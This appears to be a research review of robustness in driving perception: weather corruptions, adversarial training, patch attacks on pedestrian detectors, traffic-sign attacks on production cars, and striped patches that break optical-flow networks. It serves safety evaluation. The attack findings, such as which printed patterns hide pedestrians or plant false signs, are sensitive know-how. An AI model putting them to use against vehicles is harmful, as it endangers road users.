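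All detectors scored very low on the generalization measure, mainly because of three of the depth-based corruptions: fog, blur from sideways camera movement and blur from forward movement. These three nearly disabled the detectors, and a moving car can easily meet them, though the tests used only one severity of each. Under most other corruptions, the detectors lost a good deal of accuracy but still worked. In one example image, the detector Deformable DETR missed most objects under synthetic fog and zoom blur, while under the PGD attack it reported objects that were not there.

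The researchers found that a detector's average score on the 15 standard corruptions closely tracked its average on the depth-based ones. They therefore suggest that anyone comparing detectors can usually skip the depth-based tests, which take much more computing time. This is reasonable for ranking detectors, but a safety assessment that skipped those tests would miss the conditions in which detectors fail almost completely.

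These results may not fully apply to driving, because the detection tests used MS-COCO (everyday photographs with 80 object classes) and PASCAL VOC, and most of the segmentation analysis used ADE20K. When the researchers compared the same segmentation models on ADE20K and Cityscapes, scores on clean images agreed closely between the two datasets, but scores on corrupted images agreed only weakly. A network that handles blurred photographs of kitchens and parks well may therefore not be the best choice for blurred street scenes.

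The researchers also tested the detectors only with general-purpose attacks, because attacks written for one type of detector do not transfer easily to others. A specialised attack could lower the detectors' scores further. The researchers say they wanted to compare methods rather than find absolute scores, but rankings can also change with the attack, as those of PSPNet and DeepLabV3 did under SegPGD.

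### Real fog, snow and darkness

Synthetic weather is useful only if networks react to it as they do to real weather. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested this with networks trained on Cityscapes. They measured each network on corrupted Cityscapes images and on ACDC, a set of real road images recorded at night and in fog, rain and snow. The average score over the 15 synthetic corruptions had a correlation of 0.759 with the score on ACDC. The agreement for particular conditions varied widely:

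| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

A correlation of 0.349 means the synthetic fog score accounts for only about 12 per cent of the variation in the real fog score. Synthetic frost, which lays a semi-transparent picture of ice over the image, predicted performance in real fog much better than synthetic fog did. The poor result for night is less surprising, because night images are dark and the brightness corruption makes images lighter. None of the 15 corruptions imitates rain.

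Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that researchers no longer need to collect images in bad weather to compare networks. But a correlation shows only which networks do better than others. If synthetic fog reduced every network's mIoU by a tenth and real fog reduced it by half, the correlation would be perfect, but the synthetic test would greatly underestimate the loss in real fog. A safety case needs the actual error rate in fog, so developers still need images of real fog.

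Weather is one of several ways the road can differ from the training data. *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* (de Jorge, 2023) places ACDC, a dataset of driving scenes in darkness and bad weather, further from Cityscapes than IDD, a dataset of Indian roads. For a network trained on the German cities in Cityscapes, darkness and bad weather may therefore be a bigger change than streets on another continent.

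Large pretrained backbones might reduce these losses because they are trained on far more varied images than any driving dataset contains. *AD-SAM* (Patel, Camarena and colleagues, 2025) uses the backbone of the Segment Anything Model, Meta's large general-purpose segmentation network, with its weights unchanged. It adds a trainable ResNet-50 for finer detail and a decoder that combines the two. The model reached an mIoU of 76.27 per cent on Cityscapes and 64.74 per cent on BDD100K, a more varied set of driving images. These scores were 3.45 and 5.00 points higher than DeepLabV3's under the same training procedure.

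Patel and colleagues also report that AD-SAM kept 84.88 per cent of its accuracy when they trained it on Cityscapes and tested it on BDD100K, the best result among the networks they compared. That figure equals the ratio of the two scores above, so it may partly reflect that BDD100K is a harder dataset. It is also weak evidence of how the network would perform under attack or in severe weather. Computing the backbone's features in advance saved memory during training, but a car would have to run the large backbone on every new frame.

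Ordinary pretraining is not enough to protect a network against adversarial attacks. The network whose mIoU fell to 0.6 per cent under attacks limited to 1/255 had a backbone pretrained on ImageNet. Croce and colleagues obtained much better results when the pretraining included attacks.

### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training is the most established defence. Instead of lowering the loss on the images as they are, it lowers the loss on the worst version of each image that an attack can find:

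$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over training images $x$ with labels $y$. The procedure for each small batch of images is as follows:

1. Run a few steps of an attack such as PGD against the network with its current weights.
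2. Feed the attacked images to the network and compute the loss with the original, correct labels.
3. Change the weights to lower this loss, then repeat with the next batch.

The attack has to start again after each weight update, because a perturbation that fooled the network before the update may not work afterwards. Each attack step takes about as much computation as a normal training step, so training with a *k*-step attack takes about *k* + 1 times as much computation as normal training.

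Adversarial training requires stronger attacks and more time for segmentation than for image classification. Croce and colleagues reduced the computation by starting with a backbone that other researchers had already trained adversarially as an ImageNet classifier. The table shows their results on PASCAL VOC for one architecture, UPerNet with a small ConvNeXt backbone. They limited perturbations to 4/255 in training. The table gives training compute relative to 50 epochs of ordinary training, where an epoch is one pass through the training images.

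| Starting backbone | Attack steps | Epochs | Relative cost | Clean mIoU (%) | mIoU at 4/255 (%) | mIoU at 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 50 | 3 | 77.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary | 2 | 300 | 18 | 76.3 | 59.6 | 16.6 |
| Ordinary | 5 | 50 | 6 | 73.1 | 59.0 | 28.2 |
| Ordinary | 5 | 300 | 36 | 75.5 | 64.8 | 35.1 |
| Robust | 2 | 50 | 3 | 75.9 | 60.8 | 21.0 |
| Robust | 5 | 50 | 6 | 75.2 | 64.9 | 34.6 |

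With the robust backbone and five attack steps, the network kept an mIoU of 64.9 per cent at 4/255 and lost only two points on clean images compared with ordinary training. Reaching the same result from an ordinary backbone took six times as much computation. This comparison excludes the adversarial training of the backbone. That is fair when a suitable backbone is free to download, but a carmaker with its own backbone design would have to do that training too.

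The gains were smaller on ADE20K, where the same method gave an mIoU of 31.7 per cent on clean images, 17.2 per cent at 4/255 and 4.9 per cent at 8/255. Croce and colleagues did not test on driving scenes.

### Why weak attacks overstate robustness

Like the network that looked fairly robust after ten steps of PGD but not after a hundred, a PSPNet trained with DDC-AT looked more robust in weak tests than it was. DDC-AT is an early method of adversarial training for segmentation. The PSPNet had a clean mIoU of about 76 per cent on PASCAL VOC. In results that *SemSegBench & DetecBench* reprints, ten steps of CosPGD at 8/255 reduced this to 23.04 per cent. Croce and colleagues reduced it to 3.2 per cent with 300 steps, and to zero with their own set of attacks.

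The set, called SEA, combines three attacks that, like SegPGD, focus on pixels the model still classifies correctly. One gives extra weight to rare classes, since mIoU counts each class equally. All three start with a perturbation above the size limit and then shrink it to the limit, which helps when the search would otherwise get stuck. For each image, SEA keeps the attack that does the most damage.

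The most effective attack differs from network to network. Halmosi and colleagues measured an average mIoU per image of 49.63 per cent for an unattacked DeepLabv3 trained with DDC-AT on Cityscapes. One older attack lowered this only to 45.29 per cent, so a developer who tested with that attack alone would have thought the network almost immune. Another attack lowered it to 0.64 per cent, and the combination of all ten attacks lowered it to 0.02 per cent.

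Even strong gradient-based attacks can miss a weakness if a defence makes the gradient uninformative without removing the errors. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that SEA could overestimate the robustness of such defences because all its attacks need gradients. They consider this unlikely for adversarially trained networks.

Halmosi and colleagues applied their ten attacks to adversarially trained Cityscapes networks, again with a limit of 8/255. The results are much less encouraging than on PASCAL VOC. All figures are mIoU in per cent.

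| Training method | Share of attacked images | PSPNet, clean | PSPNet, attacked | DeepLabv3, clean | DeepLabv3, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | 66.3 | 0.0 | 67.0 | 0.0 |
| DDC-AT | Half | 63.9 | 0.0 | 64.0 | 0.0 |
| PGD | Half | 61.9 | 0.0 | 63.3 | 0.0 |
| SegPGD | Half | 59.7 | 0.0 | 59.9 | 0.0 |
| PGD | All | 32.7 | 16.4 | 34.8 | 15.7 |
| SegPGD | All | 31.2 | 20.3 | 33.3 | 20.7 |

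Training on an equal mix of attacked and clean images preserved most of the accuracy on clean images but gave no robustness. Training only on attacked images gave some robustness but cut clean mIoU by about half. That is too large a loss in ordinary driving for partial protection against a rare attack.

The robust backbone and newer architecture that Croce and colleagues used may explain part of the difference from the PASCAL VOC results. Whether their method would have an equally small downside on Cityscapes remains to be tested.

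The share of correctly labelled pixels fell much less than mIoU for the same networks. For the PSPNet trained only on SegPGD images, it fell from 93 to 83 per cent on clean images, while mIoU fell from 66 to 31 per cent. Road, buildings and vegetation fill most of a street image, so a network can mislabel many small or rare classes and still label most pixels correctly.

### Small objects can disappear from the score

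Even mIoU can stay high when a model misses small objects, depending on how researchers average it. They usually sum each class's intersection and union over the whole test set before dividing. Suppose one image shows a nearby person who fills 100,000 pixels, all labelled correctly, and another shows a distant person who fills 1,000 pixels, all missed. The IoU for "person" is 0.99 over both images together, but the average of the two separate IoUs is 0.5.

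Halmosi and colleagues calculated both averages for the smaller of two PASCAL VOC networks that Croce and colleagues had trained. On clean images, the usual method gave 72.1 per cent and the per-image average was 74.1 per cent. Under attack, they fell to 32.8 and 13.2 per cent. Judging by the predicted masks, the gap seems to have widened because the network often preserved large objects while the attack erased small ones, such as birds in the distance.

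The adversarially trained Cityscapes networks did not show this gap, so it is not a general effect of adversarial training. The gap still matters for driving, because a pedestrian far enough away for the car to brake comfortably is small in the image. A developer who reports only the usual mIoU could overlook that the network misses these pedestrians.

### When one kind of robustness costs another

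Adversarial training can also make a network worse in some kinds of bad weather. Yin and colleagues found in 2019 that image classifiers trained on noisy or attacked images did better under noise and blur but worse under fog and reduced contrast. They explained that noise and adversarial perturbations mostly alter an image's fine detail, so training on them teaches a network to rely more on broad differences in light and shade, which fog weakens.

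The evidence for dense prediction is less direct. In *SemSegBench & DetecBench*, segmentation models that did better under l-2 attacks also tended to do somewhat better under corruptions, but for detectors there was no relation between the two. This does not contradict Yin and colleagues, because they changed the training of the same network, while the benchmark compared different networks with mostly standard training. A developer who adopts adversarial training would therefore need to test the new network in real fog, even if the old one had passed.

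## How patches and context in one part of a scene change predictions in another

Fog, noise and the attacks described so far alter the whole image. A change to only one part of a scene can also alter predictions elsewhere, because a network uses an object's surroundings as well as the object itself. The change can happen by chance, as when a street has no parked cars, or on purpose, as when someone attaches a printed pattern to a sign or jacket.

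### How distant pixels reach a prediction

A 3 × 3 convolution combines each position with its eight neighbours, so at full resolution it widens the receptive field by two pixels. Most networks repeatedly halve the resolution of their internal maps. After five halvings, one step on the map covers 32 image pixels, and each further 3 × 3 layer widens the receptive field by 64.

Transformer layers make their long-range connections through a calculation called attention. The new value at position *i* is a weighted average of the values $v_j$ at all positions:

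$$o_i=\sum_j a_{ij}v_j,\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}$$

The score $s_{ij}$ measures how relevant position *j* is to position *i*. No weight is exactly zero, but one position can receive most of the total weight. If 1,999 positions have the same score and one other position scores 8 higher, that position receives about 60 per cent of the total.

*The Elephant in the Room* (Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos, 2018) describes two further ways that a change in one part of a scene can affect an object detector's predictions in another. Many detectors classify the contents of a rectangle, which includes some background, so a change in the background can affect how the object is classified. Non-maximum suppression, which deletes overlapping boxes, can also pass a change along. If a new object hides part of a car, the car's box may disappear, and another box that had been deleted for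 overlapping it can return.

Context from elsewhere in the scene is useful when an object gives little evidence of its own, as when a parked car hides the lower half of a pedestrian. *Context-Aware Feature-Fusion for Co-occurring Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a detector designed to learn which objects appear together on roads. The detector improved detection of partly hidden objects on Cityscapes and BDD100K. Shrinking the receptive field to keep out irrelevant context would probably reduce this benefit.

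Hoyer, Munoz and colleagues (2019), in *Grid Saliency for Context Explanations of Semantic Segmentation*, developed a way to find which surroundings a network relies on. They replace everything except the object with a constant colour, then search for the smallest area they must restore for the network to regain its original score:

$$\min_M\ \lambda\lVert M\rVert_1+\frac{\lVert R\circ\max(f_c(x)-f_c(x_M),0)\rVert_1}{\lVert R\rVert_1}$$

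Here $M$ marks the restored area, $R$ marks the object's pixels, $x_M$ is the partly restored image and $f_c$ is the score for class *c*. The first term penalises a large area, with strength λ, and the second penalises any loss of score on the object.

Cityscapes has separate classes for riders and other people, so a bicycle or motorbike is legitimate evidence that the person on it is a rider. In one image, a network relied on the motorbike to label the person on it as a rider. In another, it labelled a cyclist's legs correctly as "rider" but the upper body wrongly as "person", and the bicycle affected only the label for the legs. In a photograph of a cow on a road, the surroundings caused a network to label the cow as a horse. When the researchers removed them, the network recognised the cow.

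### Removing and inserting objects

Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, measured this dependence in UperNet, a segmentation network, by removing one object at a time from ADE20K photographs. They removed only objects that covered less than 30 per cent of the image, and a separate network filled each gap with plausible background. For each pair of classes, they counted the images in which removing one class raised or lowered the IoU of the other by more than a set threshold.

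Removing a car changed the IoU of the road in 21 per cent of images and of the pavement in 22 per cent. In one example, after the car was removed, the network marked a pavement where there was none. It had apparently learned to use cars to tell road from pavement.

Shetty and colleagues point out that removals strongly affected only a few pairs of classes, whereas most pairs should have been affected if the filled gaps were generally disrupting the network's predictions. They also compared unedited photographs with and without cars. The table gives IoU for the standard network and for one whose training also included images with objects removed.

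| Unedited photographs | Road, standard | Road, retrained | Pavement, standard | Pavement, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With cars (258 images) | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Without cars (149 images) | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.46 |

Retraining also reduced the share of images in which removing an object affected the road or pavement, to 9 per cent for the road and 14 per cent for the pavement. Overall mIoU rose slightly, from 37.7 to 38.5 per cent, so the model became more robust without losing average accuracy. However, when the researchers chose the objects to remove at random, many were too large to fill in convincingly, and mIoU fell to 32.0 per cent.

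Most of the difference between photographs with and without cars remained after retraining. Either the network still depended on cars, or scenes without cars are harder for other reasons, such as the lack of a kerb on country lanes.

Rosenfeld and colleagues copied an object from one COCO photograph into another and moved it across the scene in small steps. When they pasted an elephant into a living room, the detector missed it in some positions. In others, the detector no longer detected a cup or a book, or labeled a chair as a couch.

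They then measured the effect on 29 images. They counted a position as affected if the boxes for the original objects had an average overlap below 0.5 with the boxes from before the insertion. By this measure, 20.6 per cent of positions were affected. This fell to 4.5 per cent when they excluded positions where the inserted object covered part of another detected object. Most of the disruption therefore came from covering other objects, and a smaller part came from influence at a distance. The pasted objects also had unnaturally sharp edges, which may have added to the effect.

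In one image, the background inside a bounding box and the pixels outside it both affected a detector's label. The detector labelled a partly visible cat as a zebra. Blanking everything outside the box did not change the label, but also blanking the background inside it changed the label to "cat". Adding random noise outside the box then changed the label to "dog".

### Newer networks and unusual surroundings

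Larger networks show less of this dependence, but they still have it. To measure how typical a combination is, recent studies use normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which compares how often two things appear together with how often they would by chance:

$$\mathrm{NPMI}(a,b)=\frac{\log\big[p(a,b)/(p(a)\,p(b))\big]}{-\log p(a,b)}$$

If two classes each appear in 10 per cent of images, they would appear together in 1 per cent by chance, which gives an NPMI of 0. The NPMI is about 0.54 if they appear together in 5 per cent of images, and about −0.33 if they do so in 0.1 per cent.

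*Stranger Things* (Gairola, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared scores on COCO photographs where objects of the same class appear beside typical or atypical objects. Scores were 5.4 to 11.0 percentage points lower beside atypical ones. The detector Co-DINO lost 9.5 points with a small backbone and 5.4 with a large one. More training data did not help in the one close comparison. The image classifier CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned images, lost 9.5 points, and OpenCLIP, trained on about two billion, lost 11.0.

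Photographs of unusual combinations of objects could simply be harder to recognise, so the researchers also generated synthetic scenes and compared networks with people. When no other objects were beside the target object, people named it correctly 98.3 per cent of the time and an image classifier 98.0 per cent. When it was placed among objects that never appeared with it in the training data, people still named it correctly 97.3 per cent of the time, but the classifier only 67.0 per cent. Detectors did better than this classifier in the synthetic scenes, perhaps because they are trained on the location of each object.

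Adding training images with pasted-in atypical objects reduced Co-DINO's gap from 6.3 points to 1.0 in the synthetic scenes, but only from 9.2 to 8.8 in real photographs. Some of the added images came from the same generator as the synthetic test scenes, which may explain part of the large improvement on those scenes.

In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) replaced the backgrounds of 1,079 single-object COCO images with natural scenes that ranged from typical to untypical for the object. Five detectors missed 90 to 227 per cent more objects than in the original images. For most of the missed objects, the detectors had not formed a suitable candidate box, so lowering the confidence threshold would recover few of them.

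Much of this does not show up in average precision, the standard metric. Faster R-CNN missed more than three times as many objects but kept about 89 per cent of its average precision. The relative increase in missed objects is probably so large because the detector originally missed few of them. False detections fell by 33 to 61 per cent, but the researchers had chosen backgrounds without detectable objects, so there was also less to mistake for something else.

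*Right Regions, Wrong Labels* (2026) describes cases in which a segmentation network outlines an object correctly but gives it the wrong class when the usual cues change. A planner would then register the object but could predict its movement wrongly.

Most of these experiments used everyday photographs, so their percentages do not apply to driving, but the underlying problem does. Street scenes are very regular, and the exceptions matter. For example, a pedestrian on a motorway is both unusual and in great danger. Driving simulators can add their own regularities. In one version of the CARLA simulator, pedestrians appear only when they are relevant to the test, so *Fail2Drive* (2026) includes crowds on the pavement to check whether driving models overreact to them.

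### Printed patterns on pedestrians

An attacker can exploit the same connections deliberately with an adversarial patch. Researchers have also attacked optical-flow networks and planners with patches, but the tests on pedestrians show most directly how a small pattern can remove a whole road user from the output. In these tests the patch is on the person, so its influence only has to spread from the chest or clothing to the rest of the body. Influence can also come from further away. Zlotnikov and colleagues cite work by Saha and colleagues in which changing only the background suppressed detections.

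Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, argue that earlier studies overstated the danger of patch attacks by relying on mean average precision (mAP). A patch can split one correct box into several small ones, which lowers mAP even though the small boxes still give the car a reason to brake. They therefore count an attack on an image as successful only if at least one pedestrian has no overlapping box.

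They tested 11 detectors on nine datasets, seven of them from driving, and developed each patch on a single detector. On the driving datasets, the patches succeeded in 45 to 66 per cent of images on average against detectors not used to develop them. Part of this success comes from covering the pedestrian. In a comparison that also included everyday photographs, random patterns succeeded in 16 to 23 per cent of images, depending on the detector. Against Faster R-CNN, one of the patches reached 47 per cent and a random pattern 23 per cent.

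In a small physical test, one person stood still, facing a car that approached from 20 metres at about 7 km/h, while a phone inside the car recorded video. With a blank sheet of paper as a control, the detector, YOLOv4-tiny, found the person with a confidence above 0.9. With an A4 patch on the person's chest, it missed them continuously for 2.3 seconds, from about 4 metres away until the car reached them. Three competing patches caused continuous misses of between 0.17 and 0.40 seconds.

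The blank sheet shows that paper on the chest was not enough to cause the failure. But the whole approach took about ten seconds, so a car that stored earlier detections could have braked before the gap began. A car at 50 km/h would also cover the last 4 metres in about 0.3 seconds and would have to brake from much further away. The test therefore shows that a printed patch can work through a real camera, but not that it would cause a collision in traffic.

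A standing pedestrian is also easier to attack than a moving one, because movement bends clothing and other objects block the view. Wang, Long and colleagues (2026) modelled both effects in *MotionPatch*. They reconstructed recorded driving scenes in three dimensions, inserted animated pedestrians and optimised a clothing pattern across the whole movement. On 18 held-out Waymo scenes (3,572 frames), the pattern succeeded against the detector YOLOv5 in 85.0 per cent of cases, compared with 59.8 per cent when the optimisation did not include movement.

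The same pattern worked less well on detectors that differed more from YOLOv5:

| Detectors attacked with the YOLOv5 pattern | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Five other one-stage detectors | 76 to 82 |
| Three two-stage detectors | 65 to 73 |
| DETR and Deformable DETR (transformers) | 64 and 80 |
| RT-DETR (a real-time transformer) | 36 |
| Four detectors that take text queries | 19 to 40 |

In videos of a real pedestrian walking in the patterned clothing, YOLOv5 detected the person in 7.5 per cent of frames by day and 25.4 per cent at night. With a competing pattern called AdvReal, the figures were 94.1 and 80.3 per cent, so patterned clothing or darkness alone cannot explain the misses. The main text gives no distances or frame counts for these videos, which makes it hard to judge whether a car would have had time to stop. The attackers also had full access to the detector, which they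 would not normally have with a production car.

### Why attacks on signs often fail on production cars

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested patches without such access. They borrowed or rented four popular car models from 2023 and 2024 and reproduced three published attacks that hide signs from research models. They developed each patch on a public detector and then tried it on the cars.

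The tests took place on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons, in light of 25,000 to 30,000 lux. Each car started about 50 metres from a stop sign or a 25 mph speed-limit sign and drove towards it at 5 mph. An attack counted as successful if the car's display did not show the sign when the driver needed it. In every run, all the cars recognised the unaltered signs they supported.

Only 2 of the 30 combinations of attack, public detector, sign and car succeeded. Both hid the stop sign from the same car, in all three runs. This is a success rate of 6.7 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent for transfer between research models in the original papers. With only three runs per combination, an attack that works 30 per cent of the time would fail every run about a third of the time. But 84 failures across the other 28 combinations are good evidence that these attacks do not work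 generally.

The earlier *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered signs consistently fooled one commercial system in real driving conditions. The two results are compatible, since the later test also found a vulnerable car. Together they show that an attack's success on one model of car is poor evidence about other models.

One reason for the failures is that several cars keep detected signs in memory. The researchers showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove the car past where the sign had been. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present until they passed that spot. A patch meant to hide a sign from such a car therefore has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign, while an attack that makes the car detect a false sign needs to work only once.

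Suppose a car has *n* independent chances to detect a sign and an attack succeeds at each with probability *p*. The chance of hiding a real sign throughout is $p^n$, and the chance of making a false sign appear at least once is $1-(1-p)^n$. With ten chances, an attack that hides the sign 90 per cent of the time at each chance hides it throughout only 35 per cent of the time, while an attack that creates a false sign 10 per cent of the time at each chance creates at least one 65 per cent of the time. Real video frames are not independent, so the real difference is probably smaller. When Wang, Xie and colleagues applied their own measure of this effect to earlier attacks, some success rates of roughly 50 to 90 per cent fell to 6.6 per cent or less, even when the attacker had full access to the network.

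Memory is only part of the explanation, because one car without it resisted every attack, while the car that failed had it. The patches may not have transferred to networks that differ from the public ones, just as *MotionPatch* worked less well on less similar detectors. The low speed also gave the cars more time to recognise each sign than they would have in normal traffic, so the test may underestimate the danger of attacks that hide signs.

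### Defences against patches

Developers can try to find a patch before it misleads the detector. Cao and colleagues tested two such defences, PAD and NAPGuard, against their own patches. PAD locates suspected patches and paints them black. NAPGuard is trained to detect patches, so its score is average precision, where higher is better. The INRIA dataset consists of everyday photographs of people, and the other four datasets come from driving.

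| Dataset | Attack success without PAD (%) | Attack success with PAD (%) | NAPGuard average precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| INRIA | 23.3 | 18.0 | 99.5 |
| KITTI | 38.4 | 50.7 | 58.2 |
| BDD100K | 60.0 | 57.3 | 50.9 |
| nuImages | 54.4 | 48.1 | 42.9 |
| A2D2 | 43.1 | 48.4 | 49.7 |

Both defences had used INRIA for training, and both did much worse on driving images, where pedestrians and their patches are smaller. PAD often missed the patch or covered only a small part of it, and it sometimes mistook buildings behind the pedestrian for patches. On KITTI and A2D2, the attack succeeded more often with the defence than without it.

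Cao and colleagues did not adapt their patches to either defence. An attacker who knows the defence can still use the original patch, so the best adapted attack is at least as strong as the one tested. These figures are therefore an upper limit on the protection. The tests of adversarially trained segmentation networks showed how far apparent robustness can fall when the attack improves.

The sign memory in production cars does not depend on recognising a patch, so an attacker cannot defeat it by disguising the pattern. But it also stores false signs. A stop sign that appears for a second on a printed poster could stay in the memory until the car has passed it.

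## How optical-flow networks fail

Optical-flow networks typically fail by falsely matching points between two frames, and a false match in one place can distort the predicted motion elsewhere. This differs from a patch hiding a pedestrian from a detector, because optical-flow networks do not classify objects.

Researchers have built several driving functions on optical flow. *Towards Dependable Optical Flow* (Yi, Shi and colleagues, 2024) cites work on visual odometry, which estimates a car's own movement from its camera images, and on tracking moving objects. *Physically Real-time Infrared Attack against Optical Flow Estimation Networks* (You, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller by Capito and colleagues that uses flow at selected points to steer a vehicle around obstacles. These are research systems, so they show where a flow error could do damage but not how many cars on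 the road depend on a flow network.

### Matching two frames

Most flow networks first pass both frames through an encoder, a stack of layers that turns each frame into a map of feature vectors. A correlation layer then compares the two maps. For a position $x$ in the first frame and a possible displacement $d$, it computes the dot product of two feature vectors:

$$c(x,d)=f_1(x)\cdot f_2(x+d)$$

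A high score means the two positions have similar features. The layer computes scores for many displacements, and later layers turn them into one motion vector per pixel, using neighbouring positions to resolve ambiguous matches. FlowNetC (2015) introduced this layer to deep learning, and newer networks such as PWC-Net and RAFT use variants of it.

If the corner of a car window moves 12 pixels to the right, the matching scores at that corner should have one clear peak, at that displacement. Repeated texture produces many peaks. For example, if a stationary surface has vertical stripes that repeat every 8 pixels, each stripe matches itself at zero displacement, but it matches its neighbours equally well at 8 or 16 pixels to either side. It also matches at any vertical displacement, because a vertical stripe looks the same along its length.

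The same difficulty appears in the equation behind many older flow methods. If a point keeps its brightness $I$ while it moves by a small amount $(\Delta x, \Delta y)$ between frames, then

$$\frac{\partial I}{\partial x}\Delta x+\frac{\partial I}{\partial y}\Delta y+\frac{\partial I}{\partial t}=0$$

This is one equation with two unknowns. On vertical stripes, the brightness does not change in the vertical direction, so the second term is zero whatever the value of $\Delta y$. Vision researchers call this the aperture problem. Through a small opening, an observer can see a straight edge move sideways but cannot see it slide along its own length. A wider opening that includes the end of the edge, or another object, removes the ambiguity. In a flow network, the opening is the receptive field of the features that enter the correlation layer, which is only 31 × 31 pixels in FlowNetC.

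### The patch attack and its first explanation

In *Attacking Optical Flow* (2019), Ranjan, Janai and colleagues designed patches to reverse the motion a network predicts. They pasted each patch into driving scenes from the KITTI dataset and adjusted it to minimise the cosine similarity between the network's flow with and without the patch. The attack needed no labels, so they could use about 32,000 unlabelled frames.

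In one example, a patch covering about half a per cent of the image changed FlowNetC's output over roughly half of the image. A printed patch also worked in front of a real camera, and its effect disappeared when a person covered it. Patches had almost no effect on two older methods that don't use neural networks. The error of one, EpicFlow, rose only from 4.52 to 4.66 pixels.

The two networks that degraded badly, FlowNetC and FlowNet2, use an encoder-decoder design, which shrinks the image to a small internal map and then enlarges it again. The three that resisted use a spatial pyramid, which estimates motion on a coarse image and refines it on finer ones. Ranjan and colleagues therefore blamed the encoder-decoder design.

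Schrodi, Saikia and Brox (2021), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Robustness of Optical Flow Networks*, found a counterexample in FlowNetS, an encoder-decoder network without a correlation layer. Patches did it little harm. They also found that, in the earlier experiment, Ranjan and colleagues had mistakenly scaled the input colours of FlowNetC and FlowNet2 differently from how their developers had in training. A patch of 102 × 102 pixels raised FlowNet2's error to 27.59 pixels with the wrong scaling, compared with 12.40 with the correct scaling. FlowNetC was vulnerable with either scaling.

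The table gives average end-point errors in pixels on KITTI. Each patch covers 2.1 per cent of the image and is placed where it increases the error most.

| Network | No patch | Computed patch | Striped patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNetC | 11.50 | 52.66 | 46.12 |
| FlowNet2 | 10.07 | 12.40 | 21.63 |
| FlowNetS | 14.33 | 17.35 | 20.10 |
| SPyNet | 24.26 | 27.47 | 27.46 |
| PWC-Net | 12.55 | 18.08 | 16.87 |
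| RAFT | 5.86 | 8.48 | 8.69 |
| Robust FlowNetC | 9.95 | 12.16 | 13.08 |

### Tracing the damage to the correlation layer

To find where the damage arose, Schrodi and colleagues ran FlowNetC with a patch of random noise, then with an adversarial patch in the same place. In the attacked run, they replaced the output of one component with its output from the noise run. Replacing the correlation layer's output cut the error from 25.95 to 12.67 pixels, close to the error without any patch. Replacing the output of a connection that bypasses the correlation layer raised the error to 28.36 pixels. The damage therefore passes through the matching scores that the correlation layer computes.

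The computed patches contained repeated patterns, which suggested that the attack exploited the aperture problem. If so, an attacker would not need to compute a pattern. Schrodi and colleagues drew a disc of thin black and white vertical stripes, and it raised FlowNetC's error to 46.12 pixels, nearly as high as the computed patch did. Thicker, lower-contrast or diagonal stripes had less effect. Against FlowNet2, the stripes did far more harm than the computed patch, so the computer search had missed the worst pattern for that network.

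A small patch disturbs distant parts of the image because the network spreads false matches from the patch into its surroundings. A 31-pixel window fits easily inside a 102-pixel patch, where it contains only stripes, so the correlation layer produces a large area of high but contradictory scores. Later layers spread these false matches because they use neighbouring scores to settle doubtful cases.

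To make FlowNetC more robust to patch attacks, Schrodi and colleagues added layers before its correlation layer. This widened the receptive field to 103 pixels, so every window included something outside the 102-pixel patch. The striped patch raised the error of this version, Robust FlowNetC, from 9.95 to only 13.08 pixels. They also adopted RAFT's training procedure, which may explain part of the improvement. But when they compared versions with different receptive fields, those with wider fields generally had lower errors under attack.

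But window size is only part of the explanation. A striped 153-pixel patch raised Robust FlowNetC's error only to 13.64 pixels, even though a 103-pixel window fits inside it.

A second experiment made RAFT, a robust network, vulnerable. RAFT has a separate context encoder that supplies information about the first frame and bypasses the correlation layer. When the researchers gave RAFT the narrow encoder from FlowNetC but kept the context encoder, its error with the striped patch was 10.50 pixels, not much above the original 8.69. When they also removed the context encoder, the error rose to 19.12 pixels, so the narrow encoder did much more harm when the network had no second source of information about the scene.

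This weakness has a known source in the design, unlike the general sensitivity to small perturbations, and developers can largely remove it, though the method they choose affects accuracy. Schrodi and colleagues also tried widening the receptive field by spacing out the inputs of each convolution instead of adding layers. This weakened the attack too, but at the widest spacing the error without any patch rose to 18.81 pixels.

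Detecting and removing patches is a less promising defence. Scheurer and colleagues (2024) call detection defences "an empty promise" in their paper's title. *RobustSpring* (Oei, Schmalfuss and colleagues, 2025) cites that paper as evidence that attackers can use specialised optimisation to overcome defences for flow networks.

Most of these tests placed the patch at the same position in both frames, as if it were stuck to the windscreen. A pattern on a wall or another car would move through the image. Robust FlowNetC also handled patches that shifted between frames, though it estimated their rotation incorrectly.

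### Perturbations across the whole image

A wider receptive field does not protect a network if the attacker can change every pixel. Schrodi and colleagues attacked RAFT, PWC-Net and Robust FlowNetC with repeated gradient steps, limiting the change in each value to 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 5/255. They could steer the output towards any motion field they chose, including the flow of a different street scene and a field shaped like the number 42. In a test on ten image pairs, the output was closer to the attacker's target than to the true motion.

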